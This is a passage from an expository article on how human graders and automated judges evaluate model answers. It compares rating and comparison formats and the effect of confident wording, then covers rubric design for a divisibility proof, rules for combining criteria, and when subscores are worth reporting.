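People also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by giving full credit for matching verdicts and half credit when only one side called a tie. By this measure, agreement between one person and the combined verdict of three others was 62.7%. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between formats. The benchmark is rough because the two figures may combine different numbers of people's judgements, but it suggests that much of the apparent conflict between formats could be ordinary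 disagreement between graders.

The paper's examples do not show why the two formats give different results. Its abstract describes people who rated dense answers higher but favoured accuracy in comparisons. In an example from the body, people preferred a dense answer in the comparison but marked it down in the ratings. Bansal and colleagues also found that answers were closer in quality when the two formats conflicted. Small differences in attention or priorities matter most in such close cases.

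The format can also affect which model appears best. The team trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When people compared the chosen answers directly with a reference model's answers, the language model's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-trained reward model and to 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained model no longer had a clear advantage. The gains were 5.0 percentage points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained one, a difference too small, with only 553 test prompts, to show that the ratings-trained model was better.

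Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected separate ratings and overall preferences from the same graders. Each grader rated two answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose between them and wrote a reason. The scale ran from "slightly better" to "much better" for either answer. Graders could not choose a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

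The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. The agreement is much closer than Bansal and colleagues found, but the judgements were not independent, because a grader who has just rated two answers 4 and 2 will probably prefer the first.

When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, graders still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than a five-point scale does. This is plausible, but their procedure could produce similar results by chance, because they kept the three most similar choices for each pair and averaged them, rounding to the nearest whole number.

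If graders saw no difference and tossed a coin between the two "slightly better" options, three graders would all choose the same answer 25% of the time. With four graders, the three most similar choices would all favour the same answer 62.5% of the time, and with five they always would. Since each pair went to between three and five graders, the 45.5% doesn't measure how often people could tell the answers apart. A study could test this by checking whether new graders prefer the same answers.

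### An overall score and a checklist from the same experts

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, compares holistic and analytic grading more directly. Three experts in language processing graded five models' answers to 50 instructions. They gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5 before answering yes-or-no questions about the instruction's requirements, so that the questions would not influence the score. For an instruction to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, for example, one question was whether each review is a single sentence.

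Qin and colleagues converted each expert's overall scores into verdicts on which model in a pair was better, or whether they tied. They did the same with the share of checklist requirements that each answer met. Fleiss' kappa between the three experts was 0.284 for verdicts from overall scores and 0.532 for verdicts from the checklist.

Some experts being consistently harsher than others cannot explain the lower figure, because each verdict compares two scores by the same expert. The experts must have noticed different things, weighed them differently, or used the scale in ways that produced ties on different pairs. The checklist removes much of the weighing because every requirement counts equally. It is also narrower, since an answer can meet every stated requirement and still contain false information, which the overall score was supposed to take into account. The higher kappa therefore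 shows that experts agreed more on whether answers met the requirements, not that the checklist measures overall quality better.

Huynh and colleagues (2026) reused these human grades to measure how well the two formats agreed. They used Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau between the experts' overall scores and their checklist scores was 0.534, though the paper also prints 0.551 for what should be the same comparison. The two formats are clearly related, but they often produce different orderings even when the same people use both.

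The paper also compares the experts' grades with those of two automated judges. The judges used several versions of each rubric.

| Rubric given to the automated judge | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Checklist, all questions at once | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Checklist, one question at a time | 0.464 | 0.445 |
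| Checklist, one at a time, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Huynh and colleagues varied only the automated judges' rubrics and kept the human grades fixed, so the results do not show how people would respond to a revised rubric. Asking the judges one checklist question at a time helped greatly, because they tended to answer "yes" to nearly everything when they saw all the questions together. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether people do something similar with a long checklist.

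The figures for overall scores and checklists are also hard to compare. The paper's table appears to calculate checklist agreement from individual yes-or-no answers, though the discussion refers to the share of "yes" answers. Individual human answers take only two values, so tau cannot reach 1 if the judge's scores have no ties. If people answer "yes" to 80% of questions, even a judge that scores every "yes" item above every "no" item will have a tau of only 0.57. The lower checklist figures therefore do not prove that the automated judges were worse at applying a checklist.

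Judges matched the experts much better when the experts agreed with each other. For overall scores without examples, tau for GPT-4o was 0.792 when all three experts gave the same score, 0.559 when two did, and 0.220 when all three differed. The last group may contain answers that are harder to grade, but its average human score is also a less reliable standard, so the drop should not count entirely against GPT-4o.

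### How confident wording hides errors

Both graders in the example of rigour and clarity saw every quality accurately, but in practice style can affect whether people notice an error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed models to write confidently or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark several kinds of error, and checked a sample of the answers themselves.

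| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write confidently | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

These figures exclude refusals. Crowdworkers found more than three times as many faulty answers in the cautious group as in the confident group, while the researchers found about half as many in the cautious group as in the confident group. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would conclude that the confident answers were more accurate. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to contain an error.

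Judging by their percentages, the researchers appear to have checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each group. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers was about 22 percentage points for confident answers and 5 for cautious ones. Because the samples were small, the difference between those gaps has a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points. There is reasonable evidence of an effect, but its size is uncertain. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

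In an earlier experiment, one group marked errors and a different group gave overall scores from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. People may have cared less about factual errors, or they may have missed them. The analysis relied on crowdworkers' error labels, so it could not distinguish these explanations.

Separate criteria did not prevent a halo effect. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed people an answer to a different prompt. People correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory than they should have, although neither judgement depended on the prompt. People who had checked for specific errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with those errors, which is another reason to collect the overall score first.

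### Taste, errors and questions with two reasonable answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people prefer different answers in two datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four graders compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five graders rated each answer separately, and the researchers inferred preferences from differences in the ratings. Graders disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs where no grader had more than a slight preference.

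The researchers then read samples of the disagreements and classified their causes. One disagreement could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

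The table leaves out disagreements over refusals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect people's individual preferences, not mistakes by graders. The classifications also required judgement, and agreement between the researchers had kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Graders can disagree over errors because one notices an error that another misses, or because they give the same error different weight.

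One grader can also find two verdicts reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). For example, in the flawed proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6, the third step is the false claim that two factors are even. The proof is invalid if every step must be true, but valid if a proof may contain a slip that any reader could repair. A grader who considers both standards reasonable still has to choose one if the form allows only one answer.

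The two examples below show what a forced choice can hide. In each, 100 graders judge the same proof, and those who find both answers reasonable split evenly between them.

| | No grader accepts both | Some graders accept both |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 60 | 40 |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 40 | 20 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 40 |
| Recorded choices | 60 yes, 40 no | 60 yes, 40 no |
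| Graders who would accept "yes" | 60 | 80 |
| Graders who would accept "no" | 40 | 60 |

The recorded choices are identical, so no analysis of them alone can tell the two cases apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove this more generally. They recommend instead that graders mark every answer they find reasonable. Developers can then choose whether to accept only proofs that nobody could reasonably reject or also those that most graders find defensible.

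This also affects the choice of automated judge, because a judge may resolve uncertain cases differently from people. In one test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges by agreement with forced choices. Mistral Small ranked seventh by that measure but first when the comparison allowed for several reasonable ratings. The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. It reports that judges chosen using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new method.

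The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so these results depend on the researchers' assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted. The researchers tried a range of values for these assumptions, based on how the language models behaved. The experiments show that forced choices could seriously mislead a developer, but they don't measure how often people find several ratings reasonable.

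The simplest remedy is to write a rule for the uncertain cases, or to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and define when to use it. If that is impossible, graders can mark all reasonable answers. For existing forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest having graders use both formats on a small subset. In their simulations, grading 100 items both ways worked almost as well as having a complete set. Researchers who have only forced choices should compare the share of graders who chose each answer, not just the majority verdict.

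In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues instead left out the tie option so that graders would look harder for differences rather than avoid a decision. This may help when careful reading would reveal a difference, but it adds noise when the answers are equal. A study can test which is happening by having some graders judge the same pairs twice and checking whether their slight preferences stay the same.

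### What each format preserves for training

Preference data can record how much better one answer is, why it is better, and whether graders really disagree about it, all of which a bare choice leaves out.

| What graders record | Margin | Reason | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer | Not recorded | Not recorded | Only if each grader's choice is kept |
| The better answer and how much better | Recorded in broad steps | Not recorded | Only if each grader's choice is kept |
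| A rating on each criterion | Difference between ratings, though small differences become ties | Shows the criterion but not the passage | Can show whether graders differ on the criteria or on their importance |
| Marked passages with comments | Not recorded unless graders also rate the answers | Shows the passage and the problem | Shows whether graders object to the same passage |
| Every rating the grader finds reasonable | Not recorded directly | Not recorded | Also shows when one grader accepts several ratings |

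The third row shows the source of a disagreement only if graders also give an overall preference. If two graders agree on rigour and clarity but choose different solutions, they probably have different priorities. How to combine the criteria into one score is a separate decision.

**Margin.** Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using the strength of a preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

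Margin loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

Scaled loss = −m log σ(r_c − r_r)

If the chosen answer's reward is one unit higher and graders rated that answer "much better", the ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss pushes the reward model to separate the two answers by more than three units. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by three without requiring a particular gap.

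They tested the reward models on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two answers. The last column covers mathematics and coding problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

| What the reward model learned from | All tasks | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5% | 97.9% |
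| Preferences with strength (margin loss) | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| Preferences with strength (scaled loss) | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences with the scaled loss | 93.7% | 96.7% |

Neither format was clearly better. Using ratings and then preferences gave the best overall result in this table, but preferences without strength did best on mathematics and coding. Most of the differences are small. These results measure how well reward models learned from the data, not how accurately people graded reasoning.

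*HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in the series, points out that ratings can also save work when each prompt has many answers. A grader needs ten ratings to cover ten answers, but 45 judgements to compare every pair. Developers can reduce the number of judgements by comparing only some of the pairs.

Graders' written reasons show what they say influenced them. In the *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (2025), 49.4% of reasons contained words associated with correctness, 49.5% with coherence and 31.2% with verbosity. These keyword counts do not show which consideration decided the choice or whether the grader was right about it.

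Reasons are useful for checking the data even if a reward model cannot easily learn from them. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write a reason and then a verdict, and another to give only the verdict. On mathematics and coding, the first scored 84.9% and the second 90.9%. This was only one way of using the reasons, and the first model may just have learned to write plausible explanations.

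When graders mark specific passages, they show which part of the text their reasons refer to. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu and colleagues argued that a single preference gives a model too little information about a long answer. They also noted that people find it hard to compare answers with different mixtures of faults. They instead had people locate each error and identify its type.

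*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea further. Graders mark passages they like or dislike and explain why. The model then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time from left to right, and each version forms a preference pair with the one before it. The researchers found that training on these pairs worked better than using ordinary choices between two answers or pairs in which the model had rewritten the whole answer.

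For the divisibility proof, a grader could mark "two of the factors are even" and explain that only one has to be. The model would change the phrase to "at least one factor is even", and the two versions of the proof would differ only in the error and its correction. A preference between two entirely different proofs would not isolate the error. But the method depends on the grader marking the right passage, and the experts in the physics pilot often disagreed about where the first error was. If later steps rely on the false claim, the model also has to rewrite those, even if the grader did not mark them.

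Developers often average graders' choices or keep only the majority view before training. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar choices for each pair, then removed pairs whose choices still differed widely or whose average rounded to zero. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878 because this procedure removed disagreements, so the increase does not show that the graders became more reliable. The original 0.489 better reflects how well they agreed.

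A reward model trained on averaged data can also hide disagreement between graders. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the difference between its predicted ratings for the two answers in each pair. The difference averaged 1.57 points when graders agreed on the better answer, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When some graders strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average was still 1.34, so the model rated one disputed answer above the other by almost as much as when graders agreed on the better answer.

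Zhang and colleagues were better able to identify pairs on which people disagreed when they used a model that learned from every grader's judgement and predicted a range of rewards for each answer. Developers can use this approach only if they keep the individual judgements, so a dataset should include those as well as any average.

### How far results from general chat apply to reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from general chat and writing. Bansal and colleagues used varied everyday instructions, Zhang and colleagues used open-ended requests, and Hosking and colleagues studied summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. *InFoBench* includes some science and mathematics, but its checklist measures whether an answer follows instructions, not whether an argument is sound. Guerdan and colleagues' rating tasks mostly cover qualities such as relevance, fluency and toxicity. Wang and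 colleagues' mathematics and coding results do involve reasoning, but reward models made the choices, not people.

When a grader compares two solutions, the grader's severity cancels algebraically, for proofs as much as for chat, provided that the grader is equally severe on both. Differences in graders' priorities should also matter for proofs, since mathematicians disagree about how serious a gap is. Preferences about length and format probably matter less when only one of two proofs is correct, but they may decide the choice when both are correct or when the grader misses the error.

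The effect of confident wording is harder to predict. Experts who check every step may be less swayed by it than crowdworkers, but a long proof gives them more chances to accept a confident claim unchecked. Researchers could test this by planting the same false step in two versions of a proof, one with "clearly" and the other with "it seems that", and randomly assigning one to each expert. If fewer experts name the false step in the confident version, the wording has affected detection. If equally many name it but score the confident version higher, the wording has affected how they weigh the error.

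## Writing the rubric and combining its scores

Whoever writes a rubric has to settle in advance the questions that divided graders in these studies, such as how much to deduct for a false step that any reader could repair. Writing a rubric takes seven steps: stating the decision the scores will be used to make, choosing the unit that graders will judge, writing criteria, defining levels, adding worked examples, piloting the rubric, and cutting whatever proves useless in the pilot. A rubric with several criteria also needs a rule for combining the scores on them, which its author should choose before seeing any scores.

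### From the decision to the criteria

"Evaluate the model's reasoning" is too vague a purpose for a rubric, because almost any criterion would fit it. "Choose the model that writes more correct proofs" is better because it implies that a wrong verdict on a proof matters and a remark about its notation does not. The decision the rubric supports then determines the unit that graders score.

| Decision | Unit | What graders record |
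|---|---|---|
| Which model to rank higher | Whole solution | Valid or not, with a short overall scale if few solutions are valid |
| Which weakness to work on next | Criterion | Answers to separate questions about specific failures |
| Which steps to reward or penalise in training | Step | The first false step |

When labeling training data, graders can stop at the first false step. Later steps may follow correctly from the false one, and it is unclear whether to label them right or wrong.

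Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, used a published list of design choices to build a rubric for explanations of multiple-choice answers. Besides criteria and levels, the list covers who may see the rubric, how much expertise it requires and how judgements turn into a mark. The team hid the rubric from the people and models writing the explanations. This is worth considering whenever models are graded, since a model that has seen the criteria can tailor its writing to them. They also dropped candidate criteria that were too vague, including clarity.

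In mathematics, authors often write criteria as a marking scheme for each problem. The schemes in Ospanov and colleagues' grading prompt have three parts: checkpoints that earn points, items that earn nothing, and deductions. In a proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6, for example, proving divisibility by 3 could be a checkpoint, and testing particular values of n could earn nothing.

Experts who reviewed AI-written marking schemes for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* found two common faults. The more serious was giving points for stating a lemma or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. The schemes also tended to tie partial credit to the steps of the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the official marking scheme instead based partial credit on how strong a bound the contestant had proved, by any method. This approach is better for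 grading AI systems, which often solve problems in ways that differ from the official solution. A checkpoint should therefore name a result ("proves that n³ − n is even") rather than a step ("factorises the expression").

The grading instructions in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, partly do this. They forbid automatic deductions when a solution omits a step in the marking scheme, and allow only conservative partial credit for a plausible step with too little justification.

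### Levels and worked examples

Each level needs a description that separates it from the levels next to it. If the rubric's writer cannot write a sentence that distinguishes a 4 from a 5, graders will draw the line in different places.

Extra levels soon stop adding much information. Suppose the quality of solutions follows a normal distribution and graders sort them, without error, into equally large groups. The share of the variation in quality that the level numbers capture is then:

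| Levels | Variation captured |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 8 | 93% |

Going from two levels to five helps far more than going from five to eight, even if graders make no errors. This assumes that graders use all the levels. If 90% of solutions earn the top score, a five-level scale works much like a two-level one, and the rubric's author should redraw the boundaries to separate the better solutions.

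*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) compared grading scales for automated judges. When a judge had to pick the best of several proofs, a seven-point scale had no consistent advantage over a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The seven-point scale was better at finding the least flawed proof when none was correct. This makes sense because a pass/fail verdict cannot distinguish between two incorrect proofs, though human graders may behave differently.

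Detailed criteria still leave graders a lot to interpret. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two people graded 171 calculus answers with the same criterion-based rubric. They gave the same score only about 45% of the time, and some scores were several levels apart. Worked examples can reduce such differences if they are close to the boundary between two scores. Graders learn more about where a boundary lies from a pair of solutions just above and just below it, each with a sentence explaining its score, than from a flawless proof with full marks.

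Examples should also cover behaviour common in the models being graded, such as trying an approach and dropping it. One student in the calculus study made a false start on an integral, then solved it correctly. The automated grader deducted one of three points for this, but gave full marks once the researchers told it not to penalise false starts that the student later corrected.

### A rubric for the divisibility proof

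The rubric below is for comparing models as proof writers and for finding where their proofs fail.

| Field | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Validity | "Yes" if every claim that the final argument uses is true and follows from what came before, allowing for routine steps. Otherwise "no". |
| First false step | The earliest step in the final argument that makes a false claim, or "none". If no claim is false but the argument has a gap, give the step and write "gap". List false claims in abandoned attempts separately, marked "abandoned". |
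| Seriousness | The worst error in the final argument. "Minor" if a small correction repairs the argument and keeps its reasoning. "Major" if something the proof needs is false or has no workable reason behind it. Otherwise "none". |
| Overall score | 4: valid. 3: minor errors only. 2: a major error, but a sound proof of divisibility by 2 or by 3, or comparable progress by another route. 1: a major error, with some relevant true result, such as the factorisation. 0: nothing relevant. |

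"Routine" needs a definition because graders disagree about what counts. Here solutions may use three facts without proof: one of any two consecutive integers is even, one of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3, and a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. They may not just cite that a product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6, since proving that is nearly the whole task.

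Graders would record the five troublesome cases as follows.

| Case | Example | Valid | First false step | Seriousness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion through a false step | The original solution, in which step 3 says that two factors are even | No | 3 | Minor | 3 |
| Error that carries forward | Step 3 adds that the product is a multiple of 4, and step 4 concludes that it is a multiple of 12 and so of 6 | No | 3 | Minor | 3 |
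| Omitted routine step | Step 3 is corrected, but step 4 does not mention that 2 and 3 have no common factor | Yes | None | None | 4 |
| Abandoned exploration | The model first claims that n³ − n is always a multiple of 12, drops this after trying n = 2, then gives the corrected proof | Yes | None (opening claim "abandoned") | None | 4 |
| Valid route absent from the reference solution | The proof that counts ways to choose three things from n + 1 | Yes | None | None | 4 |

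In the first case, the verdict is strict because the proof is invalid as written, but the score is lenient because the proof is easy to repair. A solution that proves divisibility by 3 and then infers evenness from the values for n = 2, 3 and 4 has a major gap. It scores 2 because it gives no workable reason why the product is always even.

When an error carries forward, graders deduct points for it only once. The claim about 12 is also false, but it follows from step 3. Graders still have to read on, because a later part may contain a separate error. One of the prompts that Mahdavi and colleagues tested has a useful procedure for this. After an error that breaks the chain of logic, the judge skips whatever depends on it but checks any independent parts, such as another case of the proof. After a gap in justification, the judge assumes that the step's conclusion is true and checks everything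 that follows.

The fields overlap on purpose. A score of 4 requires a valid proof, and a valid proof cannot have a major error, so the grading page can flag contradictory entries while the grader still has the proof open. Because of this overlap, agreement on the score and agreement on validity and seriousness are not independent evidence.

### Rules for combining criteria

Many analytic rubrics add up the scores for the criteria. Suppose graders score two solutions from 0 to 2 on relevance, clarity, notation and logical validity. Solution A gets 2 on each of the first three and 0 on logical validity, while solution B gets 1 on each of the first three and 2 on logical validity.

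| Rule | A | B | Better solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 5 | A |
| Sum with validity counted twice | 6 | 7 | B |
| Product | 0 | 2 | B |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | B |
| Validity of at least 1 required, then sum | Fails | 5 | B |
| At least as good on every criterion | No | No | Neither |

Adding the criterion scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. This suits partial credit, where the criteria are parts of a task and each part has some value alone. If the task is to prove that a number is divisible by 6, a proof of divisibility by 3 is still worth something when the proof of divisibility by 2 fails. Adding does not suit validity, because good notation does not make an invalid argument more valid.

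Giving validity more weight helps, but the weight needed grows with the number of other criteria. If validity has weight w and the other criteria each have weight 1, A scores 6 and B scores 3 + 2w, so B wins when w is above 1.5. With ten other criteria on which A leads by a point each, w would have to be above 5. A rubric author who adds a few style criteria could reverse the ranking without noticing.

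Penalties can do the same job as a required condition if they are large enough. In the formula that Rao and Callison-Burch use, criteria can have negative weights:

Score = (weights earned − penalties) / (sum of positive weights), limited to the range 0 to 1

If three yes-or-no criteria each have a weight of 1 and an invalid argument has a weight of −3, no invalid solution can score above 0. If the penalty is −1 instead, an invalid solution that meets all three criteria scores 0.67.

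The opposite mistake is to make every criterion a requirement. Suppose a grader wrongly fails a criterion 5% of the time, independently for each one. A flawless solution will then pass all four criteria 81% of the time, and a flawless 20-step proof will pass at every step only 36% of the time. Mahdavi and colleagues saw a similar effect when an automated judge checked proofs step by step and accepted only those with no failed step. Compared with judging each proof as a whole, this raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 74% to 89%, but lowered the share of correct proofs that were accepted from 79% to 36%.

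Requiring a solution to meet every criterion also makes the overall verdict depend mostly on the criterion that solutions fail most often. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues counted an explanation as good only if it met every quality required for its type. Among the bad explanations of the simplest type, about 97% of those by open models and 99% of those by closed models failed on conciseness, so the label "bad" mostly meant "wordy". Using the lowest criterion score as the overall score has the same weakness, because it penalizes sloppy notation as severely as a false argument.

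For reasoning, it is safest to make validity the only requirement for a solution to pass and to report partial credit separately. Researchers can then rank models by their share of valid solutions and use the partial scores to compare their failures. They can also check how much a ranking depends on the combination rule by counting the pairs in which one solution is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, since no choice of positive weights can reverse their order.

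The number of criteria can change a score even when nobody disputes the errors. In the study by Yu and colleagues, a student had to find the local maximum value of x/(x² + 9). The student made algebraic errors in the derivative, found the critical point x = 3 but missed x = −3, and neither showed that x = 3 was a maximum nor calculated the value there, 1/6. A teaching assistant gave the answer 2 points on a rubric with a few broad score bands. An automated grader with four criteria gave it 5: 3 points for differentiation, 1 for critical points, 1 for identifying the maximum and 0 for its value.

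Yu and colleagues consider both scores defensible and attribute the gap to the rubrics. The fine rubric added up fragments of progress that the broad bands grouped together as low-credit work. But one score came from a person and the other from a model, so the case cannot isolate the effect of the rubric. Finer criteria also do not always raise scores. Over 3,945 answers, the automated grader averaged 0.40 points below the teaching assistants. Still, the case shows that a 5 on one rubric and a 2 on another can describe the same work, so scores from different rubrics are not comparable without a set of solutions graded on both.

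The researchers also graded some quizzes with two rubrics, a fixed list of points and a more flexible guide, and kept the higher score. One student who summed a series correctly but used odd notation got 2 out of 3 on the fixed rubric and 3 on the flexible one. Keeping the higher score brought the grades closest to the teaching assistants'. However, the automated grades were too low on average, so any rule that raised them would have helped. The rule is risky for proofs, because a wrong argument needs to score well on only one of the two rubrics. Reviewers had already found the automated grader too lenient towards answers that followed the familiar steps with incorrect reasoning.

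### Weights inferred from holistic marks

Instead of choosing weights, a researcher can try to recover the ones that graders already use. This requires graders to give each solution an overall mark as well as a rating on each criterion. In the simplest method, the researcher fits the formula

Overall mark = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + error

where the c's are the ratings, the w's are the inferred weights and b is a constant. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for 1,240 students' answers to four chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had graded on 27 yes-or-no criteria. The weights came out close to whole numbers, and for three of the questions the formula explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. A fit that close suggests that the assistants had simply been adding up points.

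Truly holistic marks are harder to break down by criterion. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* analysed 3,436 examination answers in a British university department, where staff gave each answer an overall percentage and rated it on seven criteria. Before marking began, a small team wrote down the weight it expected each criterion to have. The researchers then measured how much each criterion helped to predict the overall mark, using random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

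| Criteria | Expected, year 2 | Inferred, year 2 | Expected, year 3 | Inferred, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking (two criteria) | 50% | 32% | 60% | 31% |
| Knowledge and understanding (two criteria) | 45% | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Writing and citation (three criteria) | 5% | 17% | 5% | 17% |

Critical thinking did not count most, nor did it count for more in the later year than in the earlier one, though the team had expected both. A department that published the expected weights would have misinformed its students.

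The inferred percentages are less exact than they look. Several criteria correlated above 0.7, and when two criteria contain much the same information, a random forest can assign the importance to either. The same person gave the ratings and the mark, so a marker might have adjusted the ratings to fit the mark. Most importantly, the method measures how well a criterion predicts marks in a particular batch. If every solution in a batch were valid, validity would have an inferred weight of zero, even if graders would penalize an invalid solution heavily.

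A single set of weights can also hide thresholds. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each year's answers, and both trees split first on whether the range of literature scored above 60. Grades for proofs would show a similar pattern if graders required a valid argument before letting other criteria affect the score.

Inferred weights are most useful for showing graders how their practice differs from their intentions. They describe what graders have been rewarding, which may not be what the rubric's author wants them to reward. The department later adopted analytic marking, and its markers were more willing to trust a formula because of the inferred weights. A study that did the same for model reasoning could turn an unintended preference for polished writing into an official rule.

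### Piloting and cutting criteria

In a pilot, at least two people should independently grade the same solutions on every criterion. Each criterion's scores need to vary across solutions, and the graders need to agree more than they would by chance. The coherence rating in the physics pilot lacked that variation. A criterion that catches only rare failures can still be justified if those failures are serious, but then the pilot should include solutions known to have them.

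A criterion can pass both checks and still tell users nothing that the total does not. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for when to report a subscore, a score on one part of a test. For a rubric, the true value of a criterion is the average score that a solution would get on it from many comparable graders. The test asks whether a grader's score on the criterion predicts that true value better than the grader's total does. It measures each prediction by the proportional reduction in mean squared error:

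PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the true values)

For the criterion's own score, this equals that score's reliability. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applied the test to an examination for prospective teachers with 30 questions on each of four subjects.

| Subject | PRMSE from the subject's own score | PRMSE from the total score |
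|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics score was worth reporting separately. For the other three subjects, the total score was the best single guide to a candidate's true level. In a survey of 25 tests that the module describes, 16 had no subscore worth reporting separately. Simulations suggested that, to meet this standard, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores, corrected for unreliability, below about 0.85. A rubric criterion is usually one judgement, so many criteria will not meet the standard unless they measure something quite distinct.

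With two graders, an easy version of the test is to correlate the second grader's scores on a criterion with both the first grader's scores on it and the first grader's totals. If the graders' errors are independent, the second grader's errors weaken both correlations by the same factor, so the higher correlation still identifies the better predictor. An example would be four criteria with equal variances, each with a reliability of 0.60 and with errors that are independent across criteria.

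| Correlation between the criteria's true values | Correlation with the first grader's score on the same criterion | Correlation with the first grader's total | Worth reporting separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | Yes |

Comparing across graders also keeps a halo effect from making the total look more predictive than it is, unless the graders share that effect.

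Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut:

Value added = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test

The correlation is again corrected for unreliability, and a result above 1 favours reporting the score. In the example, the correlations with the other three criteria combined are 0.93 and 0.41. The equation gives 0.83 and 1.18, which lead to the same decisions. The equation came from simulated tests, so it is only a rough guide for rubrics.

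Small pilots can easily give the wrong answer. With 40 solutions, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.77, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.69 could be due to chance. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) criticises Haberman's method for ignoring this sampling variability. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to apply standard statistical tests to the comparison.

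A weak criterion can remain weak even when its scores are averaged over many solutions. Averaging reduces random error in a model's clarity score, but if models that do well on clarity also do well on everything else, the average still adds no information beyond the total. Sinharay and colleagues call it a common misconception that averaging solves the problem, and recommend testing group averages separately.

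When two criteria fail because they overlap, the rubric's author can merge them or estimate each criterion's true score from a weighted average of its own score and the total. On the teachers' examination, this average predicted the true subject scores better than the subject score or the total alone, with PRMSEs from 0.79 to 0.87. The method is a poor choice for the validity criterion, because Solution A's excellent relevance, clarity and notation would raise the validity estimate for a false argument that graders need to catch.

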